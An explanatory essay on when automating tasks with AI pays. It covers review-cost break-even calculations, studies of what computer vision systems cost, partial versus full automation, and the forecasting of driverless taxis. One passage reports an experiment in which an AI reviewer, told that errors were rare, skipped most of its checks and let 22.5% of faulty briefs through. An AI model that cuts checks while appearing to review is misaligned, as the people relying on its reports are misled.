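# When automating a task pays: AI near human-level performance and the limits of trend forecasts

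## What decides whether automating a task pays

Automation moves work from people to machines. With artificial intelligence (AI), much of that work is mental, such as reading a scan, translating a book or checking an invoice. Economists usually study automation one task at a time. A task is a unit of work with a recognisable output, and a job is a bundle of tasks. O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database and a standard source for such studies, lists about 19,000 tasks in roughly 1,000 occupations.

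An AI system can do a task well and still cost more than people, because someone has to build it, run it, check its output and pay for its mistakes. These costs do not fall in proportion to gains in ability. People tend to keep checking the output until the system is about as reliable as the workers who do the task now, and then the checking may end quickly. The return on automation can therefore change fast around human-level performance, even while test scores rise slowly. Forecasts that extrapolate from past progress are also weak around that level, for related reasons.

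### From exposure to viability

Early studies examined what computers could do. In *The Future of Employment*, Frey and Osborne (2013) worked with machine-learning researchers to label 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not. They trained a statistical classifier on those labels and applied it to 702 occupations. Those with a computed probability of being automatable above 0.7 held 47% of US employment. Frey and Osborne did not try to forecast how many jobs firms would automate or how many would be lost, and they left out future wages, the price of capital and regulation.

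Ten years later, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, asked a similar question about large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT. They counted a task as exposed if such a model, or software built on it, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it at the same quality. By this measure, about 80% of US workers had at least a tenth of their tasks exposed, and 19% had at least half. These figures, too, measure technical capacity. Eloundou and colleagues gave no timeline for adoption, and added that the need for human oversight is hard to predict, especially for tasks where models equal or surpass people.

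Exposure means that AI could technically do a task or speed it up, whatever the cost. Economic viability also requires AI to cost less than the present way of doing the task, counting the costs of building, running, checking and errors. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a small bakery whose five bakers earn $48,000 each and spend about 6% of their working time checking the quality of ingredients. A camera system that did this checking would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it costs to build. An industrial bakery could spread the same cost over many more workers' time, so the system pays above some minimum scale. In the cost model behind the example, only 23% of vision tasks, measured by pay, were worth automating.

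Newer work includes cost in the definitions. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) counts a task as exposed only if current technology can take on a real share of it at sufficient quality, reliability and effective cost. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) sets two separate limits. The machine must cost less than the wage, and a person must still be able to verify the result for no more than the verification is worth.

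A firm can leave a task to people, automate it fully, or automate it partially, with AI doing part of the task or producing a draft and people doing or correcting the rest. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) model a firm that chooses the cheapest of these three options. They argue that partial automation is often the best permanent choice, because each further gain in accuracy costs more than the last and eventually costs more than the labour it saves.

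### Which humans, and by which measure

Human-level performance means output as good as that of the people who now do the task, but published comparisons often use a different group. Andrew Ng's *Machine Learning Yearning* (2022) describes an X-ray task on which a person with basic training errs 15% of the time, a junior doctor 10%, an experienced doctor 5%, and a small team that debates each image 2%. Ng takes the team's 2% as human-level because he wants to know how low the error rate can go. A hospital deciding whether to buy an AI system for this task should compare it with whoever reads its X-rays now.

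Google DeepMind alone has used two different groups of people as a standard for AI. Its "Levels of AGI" scale ranks progress toward artificial general intelligence, roughly a system that can match people across all kinds of mental work. The scale uses the words competent, expert and virtuoso for the 50th, 90th and 99th percentile of skilled adults, according to *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024). *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Beating the median of that group would be little evidence that a system could replace a tax lawyer. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of judgement in designing research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the "expert baseline", so the baseline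 is higher than what one of those experts would typically achieve.

The choice of measure makes as much difference as the choice of people. A system may produce better work than people on average but go seriously wrong more often. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of office tasks drawn from real work, professionals compared AI deliverables with those of human experts and preferred GPT-5's 39% of the time. Other professionals then rated the cases that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that the work was acceptable but weaker than the human's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with roughly 3% catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. A win rate describes the typical deliverable, so it does not show how often these catastrophic failures occur, though they may account for almost all of an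 employer's losses.

### The break-even calculation

Five quantities are enough for a first calculation: the cost of having a person do the task (*w*), the cost of one AI attempt (*a*), the system's reliability, or the share of attempts that succeed (*p*), the cost of having a person review the output (*r*), and the loss from an error that gets through (*L*).

If a person reviews every output and redoes the failures, the expected cost per task is

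a + r + (1 − p)w

If the firm uses the output unchecked, it is

a + (1 − p)L

Take a task that costs $100 by hand. An AI attempt costs $3, a review $30, and an error that escapes $1,000.

| Success rate | Person alone | AI with review | AI without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | $100 | $103 | $703 |
| 50% | $100 | $83 | $503 |
| 90% | $100 | $43 | $103 |
| 96.7% | $100 | $36 | $36 |
| 99% | $100 | $34 | $13 |
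| 99.9% | $100 | $33 | $4 |

AI with human review costs less than the person once its success rate *p* exceeds (a + r)/w, which is 33% in this example. A system that fails on half its attempts therefore already saves money, so firms can profit from AI that is too unreliable to use without review. At a 90% success rate, the system costs less than half as much as the person with review, but slightly more than the person without it.

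Review pays when it prevents more loss than it costs. Each failure a reviewer catches saves *L* but costs *w* to redo, so the gain per caught failure is *L* − *w*, or $900. Review therefore stops paying when the failure rate falls below *r*/(*L* − *w*), which here is 30/900, or 3.3%. That is a success rate of about 96.7%.

Patwardhan and colleagues applied the reviewed formula to their own data, in which the average task cost $361 to do by hand and $86 to review. GPT-5 is 474 times cheaper than the expert if only the model's own cost is counted, but 1.18 times cheaper once an expert reviews each output and redoes the 61% that did not beat the human version. Better models would raise the second figure only up to a point, because their output would still need review. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates from the same data that review takes 109 minutes, compared with the 404 an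 expert needs to do the whole task, so the workflow could be at most about 3.6 times faster with GPT-5 even if its drafts never needed fixing.

### Why savings can come late and all at once

However much the system improves, the costs in the table's two AI columns can't fall below $33 (a + r) with review or $3 without it. Most of the remaining saving therefore depends on deciding to stop checking.

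The cost of a task can fall unevenly even when the system improves at a steady pace. Suppose the odds of success (successes per failure) start at one to one and double every year. The cheapest arrangement costs $83 in the first year, followed by $66, $53, $44, $39, $33, $18 and $11. The annual drop in cost shrinks from $17 to $5 by the fifth year, and an observer at the end of that year could reasonably conclude that the gains were running out. In the sixth year the success rate passes 96.7% and the firm drops review. In the seventh the cost falls by $15, nearly as much as the first drop.

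*When Will AI Transform the Economy*, by andreinfante, gives a worked example with the same structure. Translating a book of 5,000 sentences costs $18,000 by hand, reviewing a machine translation costs at least $6,000, and each wrong sentence in print costs the publisher $50. Savings begin at a little over 35% accuracy, reach about a fifth of the manual cost at 50%, and grow steadily until accuracy is in the high 90s, where using the machine without review becomes cheapest. The essay describes this switch as a big discontinuity, which is right for labour. In the $100 example, paid human work drops from about $33 per task to nothing at the switch. Expected cost doesn't jump, because both arrangements cost $36 at that point, but it starts to fall much faster as accuracy improves. One more percentage point of success saves $1 with review and $10 without it.

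In practice cost probably does fall in a step, because a firm can't observe the success rate directly and has to estimate it from outputs that people have checked. Lijo gives a rule of thumb for showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below some threshold. The firm divides three by the threshold and needs about that many checked outputs in a row without a failure. For a threshold of 3.3%, that is about 90 outputs. A system that fails 1% of the time would get 90 in a row right only about 40% of the time. Cautious firms will therefore keep checking for a while after checking has stopped saving them money, and a firm that stops when the system is at 99% will see its cost fall from $34 to $13 at once.

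### What the simple version leaves out

The formulas assume that reviewers catch every error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) relaxes this assumption with a rule that a single field in a document should be reviewed only if its probability of being correct is below 1 − h − c/L, where *h* is the chance of an error remaining after review and *c* is the cost of the review. The rule ignores the cost of redoing work. With a $30 review, a $1,000 loss and a perfect reviewer, the cut-off is 97%. If one reviewed field in a hundred is still wrong, the cut-off drops to 96%. The less reliable the review, the lower the accuracy at which it stops being worthwhile, and if h + c/L is one or more, review is never worthwhile.

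Reviewers also adjust their effort to how reliable they believe the machine is. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on financial briefs, 30% of which contained a wrong figure. When it was told the true rate, it let no wrong figure through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it skipped most of its checks, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with an error. The experiment covered one AI model with the costs written into its instructions, so it isn't direct evidence about human reviewers. But it shows how a workflow can keep its review step and appear faster while letting most errors through.

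When reviewers are scarce, the review cost *r* is more than the reviewer's wage. *Queue & AI* (2026) also counts the delay that each check causes for other work in the queue. If that delay raised the effective cost in the $100 example from $30 to $45, checking would stop paying at 95%. The assumption that people redo every failure from scratch, and get it right, matters less. If they could repair failures cheaply instead, using AI with review would cost less, and review would be worth keeping slightly longer.

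The result is by far most sensitive to *L*, the cost of an escaped error. If that cost is $200, review stops paying once the success rate reaches 70%. If it is $10,000, review pays until the rate reaches 99.7%. It could therefore make sense to let the same system work alone on one task and fully supervise it on a similar one. Using an average loss also obscures rare disasters, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost estimates omit catastrophic mistakes.

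People make errors too, and a fair comparison includes the cost of those errors. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the evaluation group METR measured AI "time horizons", the length of task that an AI completes half the time. To calibrate them, METR paid skilled professionals to attempt the same tasks, and the professionals succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts at the longer ones. If the person in the $100 example gets 2% of cases wrong and nobody checks the work, the human cost rises to $120. An unchecked AI with the same error rate costs $23.

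This suggests why firms tend to stop checking a machine's work when it performs at about human level. A firm that leaves its staff's work unchecked has in effect decided that a 2% failure rate does not justify the cost of review. If machine errors cost the same and are as hard to find, the same reasoning applies to a machine that fails 2% of the time. Review should then stop being worth paying for by the time the machine matches the person, and possibly somewhat before. This condition is hard to meet, because machine errors may be stranger than human ones or bring a different legal liability. In that case *L* is higher for the machine, and matching human performance is not enough to justify ending review.

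### What a trend forecast takes for granted

Extrapolating from past progress means assuming that the measure will keep the same meaning, that the curve will keep its shape, and that whatever drove the progress will continue at the same rate. All three assumptions become less reliable near human-level performance.

A test can rank systems only while they still get some of it wrong. Once they solve nearly all of it, the test is saturated, and a flat score no longer shows whether ability has stopped rising. Scores may become hard to interpret even earlier if the answer key is unreliable. Ng's letter *AI Versus Human-Level Performance, Part 2* points out that when people supply the correct answers, a human score of 90% may mean only that two labellers disagreed on one case in ten, for instance over how long a scratch on a phone must be to count. A system that scores 91% has not clearly surpassed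 people, so Ng prefers to clarify what counts as a scratch.

A score can also rise while the quantity that determines the cost hardly changes. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. It used "reliability" more broadly than the success rate *p*, to include consistency between repeated runs and the severity of failures. These qualities improved more slowly than accuracy, and on one of the paper's two tests they barely improved. Burnell and colleagues accordingly insist that test results do not replace trials in the workflow where a system will be used.

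Choosing a curve to forecast success rates is difficult because they cannot exceed 100%. If a system goes from 50% to 90% in a year, a straight line puts it at 130% the year after. Forecasters avoid this by working in log-odds, the logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate. On that scale 50% is 0, 90% is 2.2, 99% is 4.6 and 99.9% is 6.9, so each tenfold cut in errors beyond 90% is about the same step, however small it looks on a chart of accuracy. A straight line in log-odds through the same two points gives 98.8% for the third year. Another curve might fit the record equally well but level off at 95% because the system cannot handle some kinds of cases. Results from the middle of the range do little to show which curve is right. In the $100 example, the 98.8% forecast means a cost of $15 with nobody checking, and the 95% forecast means $38 with a reviewer on every task.

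Progress also requires inputs, chiefly computing power, data and skilled labour. Li and colleagues stress that performance improves predictably as developers add more of these, but with sharply diminishing returns near the top of the performance range. A steady rise in scores may therefore have required a steeply rising budget, and it can continue only as long as developers can fund it. andreinfante gives this warning about his own extrapolation, and notes that a shortage of computing power could make progress slower than forecast, while a better method could make it faster.

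Human help is one input that can run short because a system has caught up with people. Ng, writing about systems that learn from human-labelled examples, observed that developers whose system trails humans can pay people to label examples correctly, ask them why the system went wrong, and use their score as a target. Once people can no longer spot the system's mistakes, developers lose much of that help, and Ng concluded that progress is usually slower past human level. The shortage is less severe where a computer can verify the answer, as in a board game, so AI may improve at very different speeds on two tasks where it has just matched people.

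## Computer vision: why the last points of accuracy cost the most

In the $100 example, the system's success rate was fixed, and the firm only had to decide whether to keep a reviewer. A firm that builds its own system also has to choose a success rate and pay for it. Economists have estimated the cost of this choice in unusual detail for computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, because engineers know roughly how much data and computing power an image classifier needs to reach a given accuracy.

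### What a vision system costs

In *Beyond AI Exposure* (2024), Svanberg, Li and colleagues made what they describe as the first end-to-end estimate of automation. They worked out how accurate a system would have to be for each task, what such a system would cost, and whether a firm would save money by building it. They went through O\*NET by hand and found 414 tasks in US non-farm businesses that image recognition could take over, such as checking that a tray holds the right items.

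Svanberg and colleagues estimated the accuracy each task requires by recruiting people online who knew the job and asking them for the worst error rate a worker could have and still count as qualified. They averaged about nine answers per task. For 33 tasks that none of the respondents knew, they used the mean of the other tasks, 92% accuracy. Human-level performance here means the accuracy of the worst worker an employer would keep, which is lower than the average worker's. The answers are rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because few people think of their mistakes at work as a classification error rate.

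Svanberg and colleagues divide the cost of a system into three parts: engineering, which costs the same for every task; labelled images and computing power for training, which cost more as the required accuracy rises; and running costs, which rise with use. The engineering figure, the largest fixed cost in the study, comes from one IBM project in which about ten engineers spent six months and $1,765,000 building a system that then cost $242,840 a year to maintain. That system forecast demand and did not process images, so its costs are an analogy for those of a computer vision system. Svanberg and colleagues gave each system a five-year life with yearly retraining, discounted future costs at 5% a year, and compared the total with five years of pay for the time workers spend on the task.

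The bakery example described earlier comes from this study. Its five bakers' checks cost $14,000 a year, or about $95,000 over five years after adding employee benefits and discounting future savings. The engineering alone would cost $2.9 million. On these figures, a firm would need about 150 bakers to recover the engineering cost, and more to cover data and computing.

Most vision tasks fail this test for similar reasons, so the tasks worth automating accounted for only 23% of the pay for vision work. That figure assumes costs at the time and a separate system for each firm. About 36% of jobs included at least one vision task, but only 8% included one that was worth automating.

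No single assumption changed this result much. When Svanberg and colleagues lowered the required accuracy, the cost of data or the cost of engineering, one at a time, the share rose to 33% at most. Assuming that the machine's work was worth twice the person's raised it to 30%. The wages for this work are spread across many firms and many small tasks, and even a firm with 5,000 employees could profitably automate less than a tenth of its vision work. Each further portion of the work therefore becomes worth automating only after costs fall by another large multiple.

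### The price of one more point

Accuracy is expensive because error usually falls as a power of the data, computing power and model size used, so each further improvement takes much more of them than the last. Researchers call these regular relationships between inputs and performance scaling laws.

Suppose, for illustration, that error is proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.3, that 1,000 labelled images give a 10% error rate, and that each image costs $1. The exponent and prices do not come from either vision study.

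| Error rate | Images needed | Cost of this step |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | $1,000 |
| 5% | 10,100 | $9,100 |
| 2.5% | 102,000 | $91,500 |
| 1% | 2,150,000 | $2,050,000 |

Halving the error takes about 10 times as much data, and cutting it from 10% to 1% takes about 2,150 times as much. Raising accuracy from 90% to 95% costs $9,100, while raising it from 97.5% to 99% costs more than 200 times that amount. Economists call such a cost curve convex, meaning that each additional unit costs more than the one before.

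Svanberg and colleagues' formula is far steeper than the toy example. Its exponent is 0.12, which means that halving the error takes about 320 times the data. Whether a system has to match a typical worker or a barely acceptable one can therefore decide whether a project is affordable. The steepness also makes the cost estimates fragile at high accuracy. The systems behind the formula were all at or below 95% accuracy, and about 40% of the vision tasks require more than that, so the costs for those tasks are extrapolations. Svanberg and colleagues also tried substituting scaling laws from other research. They describe the effect as insubstantial in their sensitivity analysis, but are more cautious in their list of limitations, where they call for better estimates.

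### Stopping short of human level

The 2024 study considered only replacing the person completely, and argued that a system worse than the worst acceptable worker could not do this. But such a system could still do part of the task, and if the last points of accuracy are the most expensive, a firm might be better off without them. Li and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, built partial automation into their model in March 2026.

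They studied 420 vision tasks in 263 occupations and surveyed 3,778 people familiar with the work. In slightly simplified notation, let *W* be what a firm pays people to do a task and *v* the share of that work that depends on sight. An AI system saves a share *s* of the visual work and costs *K* to build and run. The firm's total cost is

*W* without AI

*W*(1 − *vs*) + *K* with AI

Both *s* and *K* rise with the accuracy the firm chooses. *s* is between zero and one with partial automation and equals one with full automation, when people do only the part of the task that isn't visual.

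**How accuracy saves labour.** To estimate *s*, Li and colleagues used entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. If a task has *n* equally likely answers, its entropy is the natural logarithm of *n*, which is 0.69 for a yes-or-no question and 6.2 for a choice among 500 species. A related measure, cross-entropy loss, gives the uncertainty that remains after a classifier has assigned a probability to each answer, with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes. The share of labour saved is

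*s* = (*H*task − *H*AI) / (*H*task − *H*human)

up to a maximum of one. *H*task is the entropy before anyone looks at the image, *H*AI is the loss that remains after the system has done its part, and *H*human is the loss that corresponds to the typical accuracy of people now doing the task. Suppose a task has ten equally likely answers, so that its entropy is 2.30. If people typically get the loss down to 0.20 and the system gets it down to 0.50, the system has done 1.80 of the 2.10 units of work, and *s* is 86%.

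The formula assumes that working time is proportional to the uncertainty a person has to resolve. The main support for this is the Hick–Hyman law, a finding from the 1950s that reaction times in choice experiments rise linearly with entropy. Those experiments are very different from the work of a radiologist with a list of probable diagnoses. The radiologist may have to examine the whole image whether the list is good or excellent, in which case the time saved would be much less than 86%. Li and colleagues themselves cite a field experiment in which giving radiologists AI predictions did not always make their diagnoses more accurate.

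This assumption also changes how costs behave near human level. In the $100 example, review costs $30 no matter how good the system is, so a large saving comes late, when the firm stops checking. The entropy model has no fixed checking cost, and the human share shrinks smoothly to zero as the system approaches human accuracy. Which one fits a task depends on whether people can pick up where the machine stopped or have to start again.

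**What accuracy costs.** For the other half of the model, Li and colleagues ran their own experiments. They took an image model that already had general training and fine-tuned it, which means training it further on examples of a particular task. They did this in 80 settings, with between 2 and 500 categories, 13 to 1,300 images per category, and models of 7,300 to 87.8 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The results gave them an AI production function, an equation that links the inputs to the quality of the system:

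*H*AI = *k*(*A*/*D*ˣ + *B*/*T*ʸ + *C*/*M*ᶻ + *G*)

Here *D* is the number of images, *T* the number of training steps and *M* the number of parameters, and the other letters are constants that depend on the number of categories. The equation explained about 96% of the variation in results that were not used to fit it.

Each of the three fractions shrinks more slowly as its input grows, and a large amount of one input can't fully make up for a shortage of another. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. For a two-category task, the elasticity between data and training steps is 0.98, so the firm can substitute one for the other fairly easily. For 500 categories it is 0.69, and the firm has to expand both together.

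Li and colleagues compared a small system with a medium one that used four times the data and about 100 times the training computation. The medium system raised the share of labour saved from 80% to 91% on a two-category task, and from 35% to 75% on a 500-category task. The two-category task gained less because it had less room for improvement, as is usual near human-level performance.

Under the entropy formula, each unit of uncertainty removed saves the same amount of labour but costs more to remove than the last. The firm should keep improving the system until the next unit would cost more than it saves. If that point comes before human-level accuracy, partial automation is cheapest. If improvement still pays at human level, the firm automates fully. If the savings would not cover the engineering cost at any level of accuracy, it does not automate.

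The toy example can show all of this except the engineering costs. Suppose people make errors 2% of the time, and each point of accuracy saves the firm $20,000 over the life of the system. At a 5% error rate, further improvement costs about $6,700 a point, so the firm continues. At 2.5%, it costs about $135,000 a point, far more than it saves. The best stopping point is an error rate of 3.9%, with people making up the difference. Now suppose that 18 firms with the same task share one system. Each point is worth $360,000 to them together, slightly more than it costs at a 2% error rate, so at this scale full automation to human level is better than partial automation.

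### From 11% to 97%

The same thing happens in the full model. When each firm builds its own systems, Li and colleagues find that automation saves 10.8% of the pay for work that computer vision could do. Partial automation accounts for 8.4 percentage points and full automation for 2.4. More than 99.99% of firms automate nothing, since most firms are small and the engineering costs about $3.5 million over five years. The fixed cost of having any system is therefore the main reason firms leave 89% of this work to people. The rising price of accuracy mostly determines how fully the few large adopters automate.

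Sharing a system among all the firms in an industry group, a fairly narrow official category, raises the automated share of visual work from 10.8% to 96.7%. In the tasks that are only partly automated at this scale, machines do an average of 93% of the visual work. Sharing a system across the whole economy raises the automated share to 99.6%, of which 95.8 percentage points are full automation. Even then, the savings stay below 4% of all US pay.

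Partial automation lasts longest for tasks with many possible answers. In the model, AI deployed at industry-group scale would automate almost all the visual work of airport security screeners, nearly all of it fully. Most of their tasks involve sorting images into 15 or fewer categories. Zoologists' visual tasks, which take up 13% of their time, involve more than 250 categories. AI would save less than half of that time and would not fully automate any of the tasks.

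The economy-wide figure is an upper bound, and the true value is probably lower. The constant *G* in the production function is fitted at about −0.3. Because it is negative, the equation reaches zero loss at a finite amount of data and computing power, but a real classifier can't be expected to do that on a task with any ambiguity. A curve that flattened out above zero loss would make the last steps more expensive and leave more work partly automated. Li and colleagues say that the equation describes the range they tested and shouldn't be extended far beyond it.

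The model also leaves out obstacles to sharing systems. Svanberg and colleagues estimated that economy-wide systems would make it worthwhile to automate tasks accounting for 88% of the wages paid for vision work, but they doubted that vendors could get there soon. A system that finds broken bones in X-rays may be useless for finding cancer in ultrasound images, although O\*NET puts both under the same task. Firms may refuse to share the images that a common system needs. Vendors must also win customers one at a time, and the researchers cite a success rate of about one in five for attempts to sell large IT contracts. They calculated that if the market served by a typical system grew by 5% a year, automation would take decades to reach its potential. With growth of 20% a year, it would reach a large part of that potential within ten years.

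They made similar projections for falling costs. If system costs halved every year, half of vision work would be worth automating by 2026. If costs fell by 10% a year, less than half would be worth automating even in 2042. These forecasts depend on the assumption that firms will keep building their own systems. A move to shared systems could take a task from unprofitable to fully automated even if AI became no more accurate, so nobody could predict the change from a chart of test scores.

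### Why 11% and 23% measure different things

The two studies measured different quantities and differed in several assumptions, so the fall from 23% to 11% does not show that vision automation became less attractive between 2024 and 2026.

| | Svanberg and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the figure counts | All pay for tasks where full replacement is cheaper than people | Pay for visual work that the cheapest arrangement saves |
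| Accuracy required | Worst that a qualified worker could have | Typical of current workers |
| Cost to build | $1.77 million | $2.14 million |
| Yearly maintenance | $243,000 | $295,000 |
| Retraining | Once a year | Six times a year |
| Firm-level result | 23% | 10.8% |

The first row matters because the two studies can count the same task differently. Suppose a system would save money by replacing a worker entirely, but would save more by doing 80% of the visual work. All of the task's pay then counts towards the 23%, but only 80% of the visual part counts towards the 11%. The second row may matter even more, because typical accuracy is higher than the worst acceptable accuracy, and on a convex cost curve, somewhat higher accuracy can cost many times as much. Li and colleagues also budgeted for 1,000 trial rounds of training during development and for eight people to label each image.

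The 2.4% that Li and colleagues report for full automation isn't directly comparable with 23% either. It counts only tasks where full automation is the best choice, and leaves out those where it would cost less than human labour but partial automation would save more.

### Does partial automation last?

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the rational long-run outcome. One of them, Martin Fleming, went further at a conference in April 2026, where he said that "partial automation is pervasive across all of these tasks", as Krass reports in *How Much Will AI Impact Tomorrow's Workforce?* (2026). Their firm-level results support this for the few firms that adopt AI, but in their economy-wide results, full automation covers about 25 times as much pay as partial automation.

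The word "long-run" is also hard to justify from this model, which holds wages and the prices of data and computing fixed. Li and colleagues accept that falling costs will widen the range of tasks worth automating, but argue that full automation will remain disproportionately expensive compared with partial automation. Even if it does, firms may still choose it. A firm compares the cost of the next point of accuracy with the wages it saves, and falling costs change that comparison even if the shape of the curve stays the same. In the toy example, the single firm would automate fully without any partners if the price of a labelled image fell from $1 to 5 cents. Partial automation will last only if costs stop falling before full automation pays, or if something other than the cost of training keeps people involved.

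General-purpose models make this more pressing. A firm can now pay per use for a model that already handles many tasks well. The developer has paid for the model's accuracy and spreads that cost over all its customers, which is close to the economy-wide case. A firm that finds such a model good enough no longer chooses how much data to buy or how long to train, so the rising cost of accuracy, which produced partial automation in the economic model, mostly no longer affects its decision.

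The rising cost of accuracy still affects developers. In a public conversation in June 2026, published as the Brookings Institution's *AI and Economic Mobility* (2026), Neil Thompson, a co-author of both vision studies, said that about 80% of the improvement in larger AI models comes from using more computing power. He compared this to car makers following the Model T with a Lexus and then a Ferrari, each better and much more expensive than the last. Rising budgets may slow developers, but they give users little reason to settle for partial automation, because the cost is spread across so many users and prices for AI models are falling.

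**Fixed costs** fall but don't disappear when data and computing are free. Svanberg and colleagues tested this "bare-bones" case, in which a firm pays only a small team, at $165,000 to set the system up and about $123,000 a year to maintain it. Even then, firms would find it worthwhile to automate tasks making up only 49% of the pay for vision work. The bakery would need around 38 bakers instead of 150. Brookings calls this customisation the "last mile" and argues that off-the-shelf models do not remove it. But a fixed cost mainly explains why small firms don't automate at all. Once a firm has paid to connect a good model, that cost is no reason to stop halfway. AI agents that write and connect software could also reduce the cost.

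**Private knowledge** is a better reason for keeping people on part of the task. In one case study by Svanberg and colleagues, a manufacturer wanted to identify its parts from customers' photographs of broken ones. A general model was unlikely to have learned every part in the firm's catalogue. Such a firm must still gather its own examples, and each further gain in accuracy again costs more than the last. Svanberg and colleagues expected this problem to be less severe for language, where models generalise better across settings and firms often have large stores of text. A model that could look up parts in the catalogue while it worked would also weaken the case for keeping people on image tasks.

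**Review** can keep people involved even if training costs nothing. Thompson gave error rates of about 5% for answers from GPT-5, a 2025 model, and said that between 3% and 7% of AI summaries contain information not in the original document. A 5% failure rate is enough to keep the reviewer in the $100 example, where checking pays until failures fall below 3.3%. He also said that programmers write code faster with AI, but the extra work of reviewing it and meeting other requirements has so far roughly cancelled the gain. He expected firms to get more out of AI as they reorganised around it.

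*Some Simple Economics of AGI* develops the point into a general model. As the cost of automating work falls towards zero, the cost of verifying it can rise, because feedback on complex work is slow and the experts who can judge it are scarce. The paper predicts that economic pressure will lead firms to use the output unverified and accept hidden risks, so the need for verification does not guarantee a permanent place for human checkers.

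The $100 example shows how this could happen even without recklessness. If a review costs $90 instead of $30, AI with review is cheaper than the person only above a 93% success rate. AI without review is already cheaper than the person at a little over 90%, and from there on it is also cheaper than AI with review. Partial automation would never be the cheapest choice, so the firm would go straight from no automation to full automation. Review keeps people in the process when it is cheap compared with doing the work and errors are expensive.

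Finally, a job can remain partly human even when each of its tasks is done entirely by AI or entirely by people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) states that fully automating an organisation is cheapest only if, for every task, the best AI costs no more than the best person after an allowance for risk. One task that people do more cheaply is enough to keep someone employed. In the vision model, this is the non-visual work, such as listening to an engine during a vehicle inspection, which better image recognition does not reduce. An outside constraint may also require people, even where a machine would be cheaper on every task.

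## Driverless taxis: from a good driver to an empty driver's seat

In taxi driving, reviewing the machine costs as much as doing the work. Companies that test self-driving cars usually put a trained employee behind the wheel, ready to take over. This safety driver has to watch the road for the whole trip, so the company pays for as many hours as if a person were driving, plus the sensors and computers. In the $100 example, AI with review began to save money once it succeeded on a third of its attempts. But a self-driving taxi saves nothing, however well it drives, until the company can leave the driver's seat empty.

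Many private cars already steer and brake by themselves while the owner supervises. Owners may like this, but it doesn't free anyone for other work. Lambert (2026), in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*, reports that Waymo, the self-driving company of Google's parent Alphabet, uses the term "false summit" for the idea that driver assistance will evolve into full self-driving. Waymo has a commercial reason to criticize this idea because its rival Tesla is taking that route.

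### Forecasts and dates

In September 2012 Sergey Brin, a co-founder of Google, said that ordinary people could use self-driving cars within five years. Ford announced in August 2016 that it would have a car without a steering wheel or pedals in ride-hailing service by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis (driverless taxis) on the road the next year. General Motors (GM) paid more than $1 billion for the start-up Cruise in 2016. Cruise's backers expected a million robotaxis and $50 billion in yearly revenue by 2030, according to *Life in the Fast Lane*, a hostile account by the transit union ATU.

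Ford and Volkswagen backed away from their robotaxi plans, and so did GM in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024). Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025. In January 2026, Musk said the cars no longer had a safety monitor inside, but *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* (Futurism) cites a report that Tesla employees appeared to be following them in other cars.

Waymo came closest to meeting the early forecasts but was still years late. It began testing with nobody in the car in 2017, according to etn.se's *Ingen vill berätta hur ofta robotaxi får hjälp*, but Waymo (2023) did not report its first million miles without a driver until February 2023. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports that the service grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, and that at this rate it would probably reach a million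 by early 2026. In February 2026 the figure was a little over 400,000. This extrapolation, made after the breakthrough, was too optimistic, as the earlier ones had been.

### The miles it takes to measure a rare failure

Human drivers rarely crash. At the US rate for 2022, the average car is in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, or more than 20 years of ordinary driving. A self-driving car that crashed ten times as often would still go 30,000 miles between crashes. Someone who rode in it every day for a year could easily think it was flawless.

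Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, worked out how many miles a company would need to drive to prove that its cars were safe. If *F* is the chance of a failure in any one mile, the chance of driving *n* miles without one is (1 − *F*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than *F*, the company needs enough miles to bring that chance down to 5%:

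*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *F*) ≈ 3/*F*

This is the same rule of three that a firm can use to decide how many AI outputs to check before it stops checking. In 2013, 1.09 people died in US traffic per 100 million miles, so a company would need 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate is no higher. Real cars will have some failures, so the company will need far more miles.

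| What the company has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human rate per 100 million miles | 1.09 | 77 | 190 |
| No worse than people, if nothing goes wrong | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Its own failure rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than people | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Estimating a death rate to within 20% at 95% confidence requires (1.96/0.2)², or 96, deaths. At the human rate, that many deaths occur over 8.8 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 400 years to cover that distance. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* objected that 100 cars is an arbitrary number, and that 100,000 cars driving an hour a day would need only 14 years. But a company can hardly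 put 100,000 driverless cars on the road before showing that they are safe, and if it keeps drivers in the cars, it measures the safety of the car and the driver together.

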